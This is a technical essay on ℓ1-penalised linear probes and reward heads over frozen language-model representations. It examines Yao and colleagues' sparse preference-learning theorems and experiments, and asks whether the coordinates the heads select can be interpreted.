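# Sparse linear probes and reward heads on language models: whether the features they select can be interpreted

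## Linear heads, reward models and the ℓ1 penalty

A sparse linear head is a list of weights, most of them zero, that turns a language model's internal activations into a single score. Researchers train linear heads to detect properties of a text, such as its language, and to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. A head that predicts preferences can serve as the last layer of a reward model, which developers use to grade a chat assistant's outputs during training. The assistant learns to produce whatever scores highly, so it matters what the score depends on.

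An ordinary head is hard to interpret because it adds up thousands of small contributions. A sparse head might use only a hundred numbers out of two thousand, and someone could in principle inspect each one. Even if such a head still predicts preferences well, several separate claims must hold before we can conclude that the model encodes human preferences in a few interpretable places. Stating those claims exactly requires some formal definitions.

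### From a text to a hidden vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. It revises those vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the sum at a token's position is called the hidden state. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), attention layers in a transformer, the standard architecture, move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately and do most of the feature extraction. In the usual text-generating models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole text.

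Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, split a language model into two parts. The backbone maps a sequence of tokens to a hidden vector h. The unembedding matrix then multiplies h to give one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. When a prompt and its response are joined and run through the backbone, the vector at the final token represents the pair. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, describe this map from text to vector as a language model with the last layer removed. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 entries.

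Freezing the model means keeping the backbone's weights fixed while training a head on top. Each text then has a single fixed representation h, and only the head's weights are learned. Freezing saves a great deal of memory and computation. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because any information the head extracts was already in the representation. If the backbone also trains, it is hard to separate what the language model already represented from what it learned from the new data.

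### Probes and reward models

A linear head is a weight vector w with as many entries as h. Its score is the inner product

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

sometimes with a constant b added. Two research traditions use this formula for different ends.

In interpretability research, the linear head is called a probe. A researcher collects labeled texts (French or not French, say), records the model's frozen representations of them, and fits w so that the score predicts the label. If the probe does well on new texts, the representation contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which have at most k non-zero weights, for more than 100 properties on seven models. Probes are also used well outside basic research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the linear probe, which it credits to Alain and Bengio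 in 2016, as a baseline classifier for Google's Gemini models, and averages the score over all tokens instead of using only the last token's score.

In preference learning, the head is the final layer of a reward model. A single weight vector w, called the reward direction, replaces the language model's unembedding matrix, and the resulting number is taken as the quality of the response. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the same construction, with the reward as a linear map of the vector at the end token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard method discards the outputs at every other position.

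A linear reward head on a frozen backbone is therefore a probe whose label is a human choice. Most reward models used in practice are different, because developers normally train the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026) is typical in that it adds a randomly initialised linear head to each of two Qwen3 models and fine-tunes all the weights. *OR Else* (2026) does freeze its backbone, a compressed Llama-3.2-1B, but its head is a small neural network with about a million parameters, where a linear head would have 2,048 weights. Even so, it ranks only 60–61% of the pairs in its own training data correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Yao and colleagues hold the backbone fixed in their theory for simplicity, but in their experiments they train reward models with and without freezing it. The features a frozen head selects are primarily evidence about the original language model, and applying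 the finding to a reward model with a retrained backbone requires a further argument.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference data contain no scores. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, which supplies at most one bit of information. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the picks to underlying scores. For responses A and B with rewards r_A = w·h_A and r_B = w·h_B,

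P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(w·(h_A − h_B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 that a rater chooses A. A reward difference of 1 in A's favor gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Replacing the logistic function σ with the cumulative normal distribution gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Yao and colleagues prove their theorems for a family that includes both models.

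Training picks the weights that minimise the average of −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the reward of the chosen response and r⁻ that of the rejected one. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, falls to 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and approaches zero as the lead grows. *OR Else* notes that the data cannot fix the zero point of the reward scale, because the loss depends only on the difference between rewards. With a linear head on a frozen representation, the constant b cancels, and so does every part of h that the two responses share, including anything that depends only on the prompt. Training the head is therefore a logistic regression, with no intercept, on the difference vectors h_A − h_B. A non-zero weight on a coordinate reflects how competing responses differ in that coordinate. A coordinate that tracks the topic of the prompt, and has the same value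 for both responses, gets no weight however important the topic is.

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting half. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change it, although the predicted probabilities become far more extreme.

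### Why the ℓ1 penalty produces zeros

Labelled preferences are expensive, and a reward head can easily have more weights than training pairs. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017) explain in their lecture notes on high-dimensional statistics, *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends*, that in this situation infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well in ordinary least-squares regression. At least one input has a positive weight in one of these vectors and a negative weight in another, so the sign of its weight is arbitrary and the weight can't be interpreted. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on the weights to the loss.

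If the aim is a short list of inputs, the obvious thing to penalise is the number of non-zero weights, which statisticians call the ℓ0 norm (loosely, since it is not a true norm). The trouble is the search. There are roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 2,048, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. Two tractable penalties are in common use:

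- the ℓ1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|), which in linear regression gives the method known as the lasso;
- the ℓ2 penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²), which gives ridge regression.

Here λ controls how strongly large weights are penalised. Both penalties are convex, so if the loss is also convex, any local minimum is a global minimum. Yao and colleagues add the ℓ1 penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss in their 2025 experiment on penalised reward heads.

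Only the ℓ1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs on a common scale, because each weight can then be solved for separately. Let a be the weight that an input would get with no penalty, and suppose a is positive. The ℓ1 problem is to minimise ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. Reducing w from a towards zero increases the first term at a rate of a − w and decreases the penalty at a rate of λ, which stays the same however small w becomes. The two rates are equal at w = a − λ, which is the solution if it is above zero. If a is smaller than λ, the penalty decreases faster than the first term increases all the way down, so the solution is w = 0. The same argument applies to negative weights with the signs reversed.

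With the ℓ2 penalty the downward force is λw, which fades away as w shrinks. The balance falls at w = a/(1 + λ), and that is zero only if a was zero to begin with. For λ = 0.5 the results are:

| Unpenalised weight | With ℓ1 penalty | With ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.20 |

The ℓ1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight and stops at zero, while the ℓ2 penalty divides every weight by the same factor. The support of the ℓ1 solution, the set of inputs whose weights are not zero, consists of the first two inputs. The ℓ2 solution keeps all three. (Some texts, Tibshirani and Wasserman's notes among them, also write the ℓ2 penalty without the factor of ½, which changes the divisor to 1 + 2λ.)

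The relative sizes of the surviving weights are also a poor guide to the relative importance of the inputs. Here the ℓ1 penalty raises the ratio of the first input's weight to the second's from a bit more than three to fifteen. The scale of the inputs matters as well, because the penalty depends on the size of a weight, not on what the weight contributes. An input that varies a tenth as much needs ten times the weight for the same effect, and so incurs ten times the penalty.

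With the Bradley–Terry loss, the solution no longer has such a simple formula, but a weight still stays at zero when moving it would reduce the loss more slowly than it would increase the penalty. Correlated inputs are a bigger complication because the weights can no longer be solved for separately. Whether one input gets a nonzero weight depends on which others are already in the head.

Tibshirani and Wasserman also explain the penalty geometrically. The weight vectors within a given ℓ1 budget form a diamond, and the best fit tends to land on a corner or an edge, where some weights are zero. An ℓ2 budget gives a round ball, which has no corners. The diamond's corners lie on the coordinate axes. For a hidden state h, a coordinate is one entry, say the 517th. A direction is any unit vector in the same space, and reading h along a direction usually mixes many coordinates. For example, (0.6,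 0.8, 0, …, 0) mixes the first two, while (1, 0, 0, …, 0) picks out the first alone. The ℓ1 penalty favours heads that read few coordinates, but a model may store a meaningful property along a direction that matches no single coordinate.

### The inference in five steps

Getting a readable account of human preferences from a sparse, accurate head depends on five claims. "Units" means the items the head selects from, which may be coordinates of h, neurons in an MLP layer or entries of a learned dictionary.

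1. A sparse head predicts preferences well.
2. Its support is the right one.
3. The units it chooses among are meaningful ones.
4. A person can say what the selected units represent.
5. These units are what the reward model uses and what raters value.

Each claim can fail while all the earlier ones hold. Good prediction is the easiest to establish, but Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear head can predict well even from an untrained network. They fed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a neural network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear head recovered both variables almost perfectly. The difference from a trained network appeared only in the reverse direction, when predicting the representation from the variables. The two variables explained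 about 20% of the variance in the random network's representation, compared with 99% in a network of the same design that had been trained to recover them, with a penalty on large weights. The heads in that simulation were dense and the targets free of noise, and the pretrained models in the study were vision models. A head restricted to a handful of random features would presumably do much worse, so sparsity offers some protection against this failure, but the other claims can still fail.

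A head can predict well from the wrong support. For instance, when two coordinates carry nearly the same information, noise in the sample can determine which one the penalty keeps. Even the best available support can consist entirely of coordinates that are arbitrary mixtures of unrelated properties. A coordinate can also respond consistently to something in the text that people have no word for.

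Even a correct description of a unit does not establish what the unit does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but leaves open whether the model depends on it. A sparse reward head depends on the units it selects by construction, but other reward models that one hopes to explain with it, such as one with a dense head or a retrained backbone, may not. The selected units may also differ from what raters care about. If accurate answers in the data tend to be long, a unit that tracks length will predict the choices of raters who care about accuracy.

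## An ℓ1-penalised reward head: the theory and the experiment

Yao and colleagues presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Their main aim was to learn preferences from less data. If preferences depend on only a few of a hidden state's coordinates, a method that exploits this should need fewer comparisons. Most of the paper consists of theorems about the size of this reduction, followed by experiments on small language models. They discuss interpretation near the end, where they conclude that the ℓ1 penalty "selects a small and informative subset of features". The results give decent support to the first of the five claims, that a sparse head can predict preferences well, but much less support to the description of the selected features as "informative".

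### The sparse preference model

The starting point is a slightly more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = F(w*·(h_A − h_B)/τ).

Here w* is the unobserved true weight vector, and τ is the amount of noise in the choices. With the logistic function and τ = 1, this is the earlier formula. When two rewards differ by 1, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 73% to more than 99.99%. The sparsity assumption is that w* has at most k non-zero entries. Two further assumptions are that w* has length at most B and that no two representations are more than L apart.

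Yao and colleagues motivate sparsity with everyday choices. Someone buying a phone may care about the price, the camera and the interface, and hardly at all about where it was made. That seems right about people, but the entries of a hidden state are not named attributes like price. If raters care about only three properties of a response and the language model spreads each one over all 2,048 coordinates, w* could still be dense. Whether w* is sparse therefore also depends on how the language model arranges information, which the phone example doesn't address.

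The estimator is the weight vector that minimises

(1/n) Σ −ln F(w·(h⁺ − h⁻)/τ) + β(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

where the sum runs over the n training pairs and β has the role that λ had earlier. Nobody has to know k in advance.

They score an estimate ŵ by averaging the squared difference between the estimated and true reward differences over the training pairs. A pair with a true difference of 1.2 and an estimate of 0.9 contributes 0.09. In matrix form the error is (ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*), where Σ, the Gram matrix, describes how strongly the coordinates of the difference vectors vary and how they vary together. This is an error in rewards, so it stays the same when weight moves between two coordinates that always rise and fall together.

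### How much data sparsity saves

Without sparsity, the smallest error that any method can guarantee for every possible w* scales as d/n. With k non-zero weights in known positions, it would scale as k/n. Having to find the positions adds a logarithmic factor, making the rate k·ln(d/k)/n. The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of positions. Identifying which 92 of 2,048 weights are non-zero takes about 537 bits, and each comparison supplies at most one bit.

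The method that reaches this rate searches every possible support, which is intractable. For the ℓ1 estimator, Yao and colleagues prove two weaker guarantees, a slow rate that holds under mild assumptions and a fast rate that needs an extra condition on Σ. The table uses d = 2,048 and k = 92, the number of non-zero weights in one of their experiments, and omits all constants.

| Setting | Rate | n = 800 | n = 3,200 |
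|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity | d/n | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Sparse, best possible | k·ln(d/k)/n | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Sparse, ℓ1, fast | k·ln(d)/n | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Sparse, ℓ1, slow | √(k·ln(d)/n) | 0.94 | 0.47 |

The best sparse method needs roughly a seventh as many comparisons as a method that ignores sparsity, since k·ln(d/k) is about 285. The ℓ1 estimator at its fast rate needs closer to a third as many, since k·ln(d) is about 700.

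These figures compare rates of growth and are not predicted errors, because the constants are large. With B = L = τ = 1, the leading constant in the bound for the exhaustive search is about 1,300, so at n = 800 the bound on the error is about 460. Under the same assumptions, the true and estimated reward differences both lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error is at most 4 anyway. The bound drops below 4 only at around 90,000 pairs. Such loose bounds are common for results of this type, and the looseness doesn't invalidate the comparison of rates.

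The slow-rate theorem bounds the error in terms of the sum of the absolute entries of w*. The number of non-zero entries, k, enters only because a k-sparse vector of length 1 has a sum of at most √k, which is 9.6 for k = 92. A vector of length 1 with entries proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/2,048 has no zero entries, yet its sum is only 6.4, so the slow-rate guarantee is better for it than for some 92-sparse vectors. An ℓ1 head can therefore predict well when the true weights are a few large ones followed by a long tail of small ones, so its success would not show that the tail is absent.

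### The condition behind the fast rate

For the fast rate, Σ must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. Consider changing the weights by a vector v that is concentrated on a set S of at most k coordinates, meaning that the absolute changes outside S add up to no more than three times those inside. The condition requires

vᵀΣv ≥ ½‖v‖²

for every such v. In words, any concentrated change to the weights must produce a noticeable change in the rewards on the training pairs.

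The condition fails easily when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the differences in two coordinates have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives ‖v‖² = 2 and vᵀΣv = 2(1 − ρ), so the condition fails when ρ exceeds 0.5. One such pair among 2,048 coordinates is enough to make it fail. Yao and colleagues report no correlations for the hidden states in their experiments, so it is unknown whether the fast rate applies to them.

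They also mention a stronger condition, incoherence, which requires every entry of Σ to be within 1/(32k) of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. For k = 92 the tolerance is 0.00034. Even if the coordinates were uncorrelated in the population, the typical sampling error of a correlation at n = 800 would be about 0.035, roughly a hundred times the tolerance. Their proof of the fast rate uses incoherence once, to keep any coordinate from being too large, but a simple bound on the size of each coordinate would be enough.

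The restricted eigenvalue condition is also in some tension with the assumption that L stays fixed as d grows. Applied to one coordinate at a time, the condition requires each coordinate's differences to have a mean square of at least ½, so with 2,048 coordinates L must be at least 32. But the constant in the fast-rate bound depends on the largest reward difference that B and L allow, and for the Bradley–Terry model it grows exponentially with that difference. With B = τ = 1, increasing L from 1 to 32 raises the constant from about 7,000 to more than 10³⁰. A proof that used the reward differences that actually occur could probably avoid this, so I see this as a gap in the guarantee more than as evidence against the rate.

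### Sparse along which axes?

The lower bound, the theorem that no method can beat k·ln(d/k)/n, has a problem that affects coordinates. The usual way to prove such a bound is to construct many candidate weight vectors whose rewards differ substantially but which produce such similar choices that n comparisons cannot tell them apart. Here the candidates should all be k-sparse, because the theorem is about such vectors.

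Yao and colleagues begin with vectors that have k ones and zeros elsewhere. They then rescale the entries and multiply by the matrix of eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions along which the difference vectors vary independently. Each resulting candidate is a mixture of k eigenvectors, so it is sparse in the eigenvector basis but generally dense in the original coordinates. For example, if there are two correlated coordinates with equal variance, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and a candidate built from one of them uses both coordinates.

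So the proof as written covers sparse vectors in the original coordinates only when the eigenvectors coincide with the coordinate axes, that is, when the coordinates are uncorrelated. The bound may well hold more widely, since sparse linear regression has a lower bound of the same form, and one can build the candidates directly in the original coordinates if these are close to uncorrelated. This restriction does not apply to the upper bounds.

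The statistical advantage depends on w* having few non-zero entries along some set of axes. The theorems work equally well whether those axes are eigenvectors, the model's own coordinates, or any rotation of either, so any reason to expect sparsity along the model's own coordinates has to come from evidence about language models.

### The experiments

Yao and colleagues first tested the estimator on synthetic data with 100 coordinates. They drew the features independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, assigned random weights to k randomly chosen coordinates, and generated choices from the Bradley–Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the ℓ1 estimator had a lower error than the unpenalised one, especially when w* was very sparse or there were few comparisons. In a separate search over β, the best value fell roughly as 1/√n as n increased from 10 to 100,000, as the theorems suggest. These results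 confirm the theory for data that meet its main assumption, since w* was sparse in the coordinates by construction.

The important experiment here froze the backbone of Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of the head. It used two datasets, rm-static and SHP. The rm-static dataset has 76,300 prompts, each with two machine-written responses and a human annotator's choice between them, while SHP contains naturally occurring text that people wrote. The experiment used β = 0.5/√n without tuning, which gives 0.018 at n = 800 and 0.009 at n = 3,200, and ran five trials for each setting.

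The penalised head beat the unpenalised one at every sample size on both datasets, and they put the improvement in accuracy at 3% or more. (They plot the accuracies without tabulating them. Elsewhere in the paper "0.9%" describes a rise from 66.8% to 67.7%, so presumably these are percentage points too.) They give the share of non-zero weights at two sample sizes:

| Dataset | n | Share of weights not zero | Number of coordinates |
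|---|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 800 | 4.5% | about 92 |
| rm-static | 3,200 | 7.5% | about 154 |
| SHP | 800 | 4.2% | about 86 |
| SHP | 3,200 | 7.2% | about 147 |

A head that used fewer than 100 of the 2,048 coordinates predicted human choices better than a head that could use all of them. This is solid evidence for the first claim, though it comes from only one small backbone.

They also trained whole reward models, backbone included, with the ℓ1 penalty on the final layer only. The test accuracies were:

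| Dataset | Model | No penalty | ℓ1 penalty | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rm-static | Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 1.3 |
| rm-static | Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 0.9 |
| rm-static | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 1.0 |
| SHP | Pythia-70M | 60.8% | 62.1% | 1.3 |
| SHP | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 65.5% | 1.1 |
| SHP | Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |

The gains are consistent but probably slightly overstated, because each penalised figure is the best average among 13 values of β, while the baseline had only one. If accuracy varied by one point between random seeds, and independently from one β to the next, the best of 13 five-trial averages would be about 0.75 points too high with no real effect. The paper partly corrects for this by fitting a smooth curve of accuracy against β on rm-static. The curve gives a gain of 0.9 points for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, compared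 with 1.3 and 0.9 in the table. The penalised models also beat the baseline over a wide range of β, which selection alone would not easily explain.

These results provide little evidence about sparsity, though. Yao and colleagues don't report the number of non-zero weights for the fully trained models. Training the backbone also makes the penalty partly avoidable. If the backbone doubles every entry of h and the head halves every weight, the rewards stay the same and the penalty drops by half.

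### Would any shrinkage have worked?

The frozen experiment compares the penalised head with an unpenalised one, which is prone to serious overfitting when it has more weights than training pairs. With 800 difference vectors in 2,048 dimensions, some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, even if the labels are coin flips, unless some difference vectors are linearly dependent on others. Scaling up that weight vector always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. If training continues long enough, the head settles into the direction that makes the smallest reward difference in the training set as large as possible for a given length of w. The hardest pairs determine that direction, including pairs the rater labelled carelessly.

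Having more data than weights does not immediately solve this problem. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear head without an intercept can almost certainly fit n random labels perfectly as long as n is clearly below 2d (again barring special dependencies among the vectors). Here 2d is 4,096, so the unpenalised head can still fit random labels at n = 3,200.

An ℓ2 penalty would also help, without setting any weights to zero. A strong one keeps all the weights small, so the predicted probabilities stay near 0.5 and every pair has about the same influence on the fit. The head then points along the average of h⁺ − h⁻ over the training set, and one carelessly labelled pair contributes 1/800 of that average.

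Weaker ℓ2 penalties act more selectively, shrinking the head most along directions in which the responses differ little. In least-squares regression, the standard formula for such a head's effective number of free parameters is the sum of s²/(s² + λ) over all the eigenvectors, where s² is the variance along each one. Suppose 100 directions have a variance of 1, the other 1,948 have a variance of 0.001, and λ is 0.05. The sum is then about 133, so the head would be about as resistant to noise as one with 133 free weights, even though all 2,048 of its weights would be non-zero.

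Yao and colleagues report no ℓ2-penalised head, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from setting weights to zero and how much from keeping them small. They list weight decay of 0.1, a form of ℓ2 shrinkage, among the settings for their real-data experiments, but at their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ it has almost no effect. In the most common implementation, the decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 10⁻⁶ at every training step. One pass through all of rm-static in batches of 16 takes about 4,800 steps, so the decay shrinks the weights by about half a percent.

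The missing comparison with an ℓ2 head would take little compute, since both heads train on the same stored vectors. If a properly tuned ℓ2 head matched the ℓ1 head, that would suggest that any sensible shrinkage helps at these sample sizes. A clear advantage for ℓ1 would be more interesting, because it would suggest that the useful information is concentrated in some coordinates. Rotating the representation at random before fitting would be a sharper test of this, since rotation can change an ℓ1 head's predictions but not an ℓ2 head's. ℓ2 would probably recover most of the three points, but this is only a guess.

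### What the number of coordinates measures

The count of 92 coordinates depends heavily on β, which the researchers chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how many features preferences depend on.

If every weight starts at zero and τ = 1, a coordinate enters the head under the Bradley–Terry loss only if its average difference between chosen and rejected responses exceeds 2β in absolute value. With β = 0.5/√n, this threshold is 1/√n, or 0.035 at n = 800 and 0.018 at n = 3,200. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the threshold, so coordinates with smaller average differences can enter.

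That explains why the support can grow. If preferences depended on a small fixed set of roughly uncorrelated coordinates, the number of selected coordinates should level off once the threshold was low enough to admit all of them. Instead, it rose by about two thirds on both datasets. Two sample sizes are limited evidence, but the pattern fits many weak contributions at least as well as a few strong ones.

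Noise can pass the threshold as well. If a coordinate has nothing to do with the choices, its average difference is still not exactly zero in a finite sample. It fluctuates with a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the typical size of the difference in that coordinate. What matters is therefore how s compares with 1, whatever the sample size:

| Typical difference s | Share of irrelevant coordinates that pass | Out of 2,048 |
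|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | about 650 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | about 93 |
| 0.33 | 0.3% | about 6 |

This calculation is rough because it treats the coordinates as uncorrelated and ignores how the threshold shifts once other weights are in the head. The match between 93 and the reported 92 is a coincidence, since I picked s = 0.5 as a round number. Still, a head trained on coin flips could have a support of about the reported size, so we can't infer from the size alone whether the coordinates matter. The accuracy on unseen pairs is better evidence, because a head trained on coin flips would not achieve it. It shows that the support as a whole contains some signal, but not how many of the 92 coordinates contribute to it.

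The theorems call for a larger β for this reason. Their formula includes the factor √(ln 2d + ln(1/δ)), which keeps every irrelevant coordinate below the threshold with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and the constants that Yao and colleagues compute for B = L = 1, the slow-rate theorem sets β at about 3.5/√n times the typical difference in the most variable coordinate. The experiment's β, 0.5/√n, is that large only if this difference is no more than about 0.14. Yao and colleagues do not report the scale of the hidden states.

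### How the zeros came about

A more basic question is which weights the counts treat as zero. Only the exact solution of an ℓ1-penalised problem has exact zeros, and ordinary gradient training rarely reaches it. The penalty moves a weight towards zero by a fixed amount at each step, so a weight that is already closer to zero than that amount overshoots, changes sign and comes back on the next step. Proximal gradient methods and coordinate descent avoid this by setting a weight to zero whenever a step would carry it across. Yao and colleagues mention both families as ways to solve the ℓ1-penalised problem, but they do not state which optimiser trained the frozen head, or whether a weight had to be exactly zero to count as zero.

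The training settings that Yao and colleagues list are unlikely to have produced the sparsity they report. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.018, the penalty moves a weight by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step of plain gradient descent. A randomly initialised weight of 0.01 would need more than 50,000 steps to reach zero, but one pass through 800 pairs in batches of 16 takes only 50. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam take larger steps, of up to roughly 10⁻⁵, but would still need about a thousand. The frozen head was presumably trained with different settings. The instructions published with their code support this, because they give the frozen experiment a separate script from full fine-tuning.

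It is unclear how the script counted the zeros. If it uses a proximal method or something similar, the counts are accurate. If it counts every weight below some cutoff as zero, the 4.5% depends on the cutoff as well as on β, and the head that achieved the reported accuracy may have used many small weights that the count leaves out. Anyone who wants to build on the figure of 92 should check the code first.

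Yao and colleagues do not identify the selected coordinates. They do not show which texts give a selected coordinate a high value, or report whether the same coordinates were selected across the five trials, the two sample sizes or the two datasets. They also do not compare the selected 92 with 92 coordinates picked at random, which would be the simplest way to give "informative" a definite meaning. Random coordinates might do well if the language model spreads preference-related information across many coordinates. It is also unclear whether the frozen-head result has been independently replicated.

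## Predicting well and selecting the right inputs

A fitted head can be accurate in three ways. Its reward differences can be close to the true ones, its weights can be close to the true weights, or its support can be the true support. Yao and colleagues' error measure covers only the rewards. The usual measure for the weights is ‖ŵ − w*‖², the sum of squared differences. Accurate rewards do not guarantee accurate weights. For example, if two coordinates are identical, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) make the same predictions even though they are orthogonal.

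Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, a head with nearly correct rewards must also have nearly correct weights. The fast-rate theorem therefore bounds both errors, and its bound on the weight error is twice its bound on the reward error.

Neither bound restricts the support. Suppose w* has 92 non-zero weights out of 2,048, and an estimate gets those exactly right but puts 0.001 on each of the other 1,956. The squared error in the weights is only 0.002, but the estimate has no zeros. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) notes that, in general, convergence of the weights to their true values doesn't imply convergence of the support, or the reverse. The support matters most for interpretation because it is the list of inputs that someone would inspect.

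### A three-input example

The ℓ1 penalty can select a wrong input even with unlimited data. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated inputs with true weights of 1, and let x₃ have a true weight of 0 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three have variance 1. With squared-error loss and unlimited data, the head minimises

½(w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|).

When the loss plus the penalty is at its minimum, an input with a positive weight has a covariance of exactly λ with the residual, the part of the outcome that the head does not explain. An input with zero weight has a covariance between −λ and λ with the residual. Otherwise, changing some weight would reduce the loss plus the penalty.

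Now try leaving x₃ out. The other two weights are then 1 − λ each, and the leftover is λx₁ + λx₂. Its covariance with x₃ is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, which exceeds λ, so x₃ has to come in. With all three weights positive, the conditions are

- (1 − w₁) − 0.6w₃ = λ
- (1 − w₂) − 0.6w₃ = λ
- 0.6(1 − w₁) + 0.6(1 − w₂) − w₃ = λ

and the solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1 − 1.43λ and w₃ = 0.71λ. This holds for λ below 0.7. Above that, x₁ and x₂ drop out, and x₃ is the only input left until λ reaches 1.2.

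| λ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

No value of λ gives the correct support. The sparsest non-empty head, the one that looks easiest to interpret, contains only the irrelevant input. Meanwhile both the prediction error and the error in the weights go to zero as λ shrinks. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 − 0.6√2, or about 0.15, so a change v in the weights always changes the rewards by at least 0.15‖v‖² in mean square. (Yao and colleagues require ½, but any positive constant will do if one accepts a looser bound.)

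In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) simulated the same design with 200 inputs, 200 observations and some noise. When the correlation was above 0.5, the lasso always included the third input.

### The irrepresentable condition

The threshold of 0.5 comes from a general rule called the irrepresentable condition. It uses the coefficients from an ordinary regression of each irrelevant input on the relevant ones, with the sign reversed for any relevant input whose true weight is negative. The sum of these coefficients must be below 1 in absolute value for every irrelevant input. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), Zhao and Yu used the condition in 2006 to characterise when the lasso selects the right inputs with the right signs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call it sufficient and almost necessary, where "almost"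 refers to sums of exactly 1.

*A Component Lasso* (2013) paraphrases the condition to mean that the good variables are not too highly correlated with the nuisance variables. This is a fair summary, but it can hide how small correlations add up. If 92 uncorrelated coordinates are relevant and an irrelevant one has a correlation of just 0.02 with each, the total is 1.84 when the signs line up, and the condition fails. The smallest eigenvalue is still 0.81, so the restricted eigenvalue condition holds comfortably, even with the constant of ½. If the signs are random, the total is typically only about 0.19. In the three-input example, changing the true weights to 1 and −1 makes the total zero, so the condition holds. The condition therefore depends on the support and signs of w*. Both are unknown for real preference data, so nobody can check the condition directly there.

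Chance correlations matter too. Suppose all 2,048 coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and 92 are relevant. In a sample of n, the total for an irrelevant coordinate has a standard deviation of about √(k/(n − k)), which is 0.36 for n = 800. Around 11 of the 1,956 irrelevant coordinates would exceed 1 by chance. For the largest total to stay below 1, n must be above roughly 2k·ln(d − k) + k + 1, or about 1,490. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proves that for linear regression with independent normal inputs, the probability that the lasso recovers the support approaches one above this threshold and zero below it as the problem grows. (The abstract of the early version omits the factor k in the first term of the formula, apparently by a slip.) Yao and colleagues report sparsity for two sample sizes, 800 and 3,200. The first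 is below the threshold and the second above it if k is 92 and the coordinates are independent, though independence is surely too favorable an assumption.

For a reward head, the matrix in the condition changes slightly because, near the true weights, the Bradley–Terry loss behaves like a squared error in which each pair counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the observed choice. A pair that raters split evenly counts 0.25, and one on which they agree 95% of the time counts about 0.05, so correlations between features matter most in pairs where raters are closely divided. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty, 2010) studies support recovery with penalised logistic regression, which it uses to find the connections in a network of binary variables.

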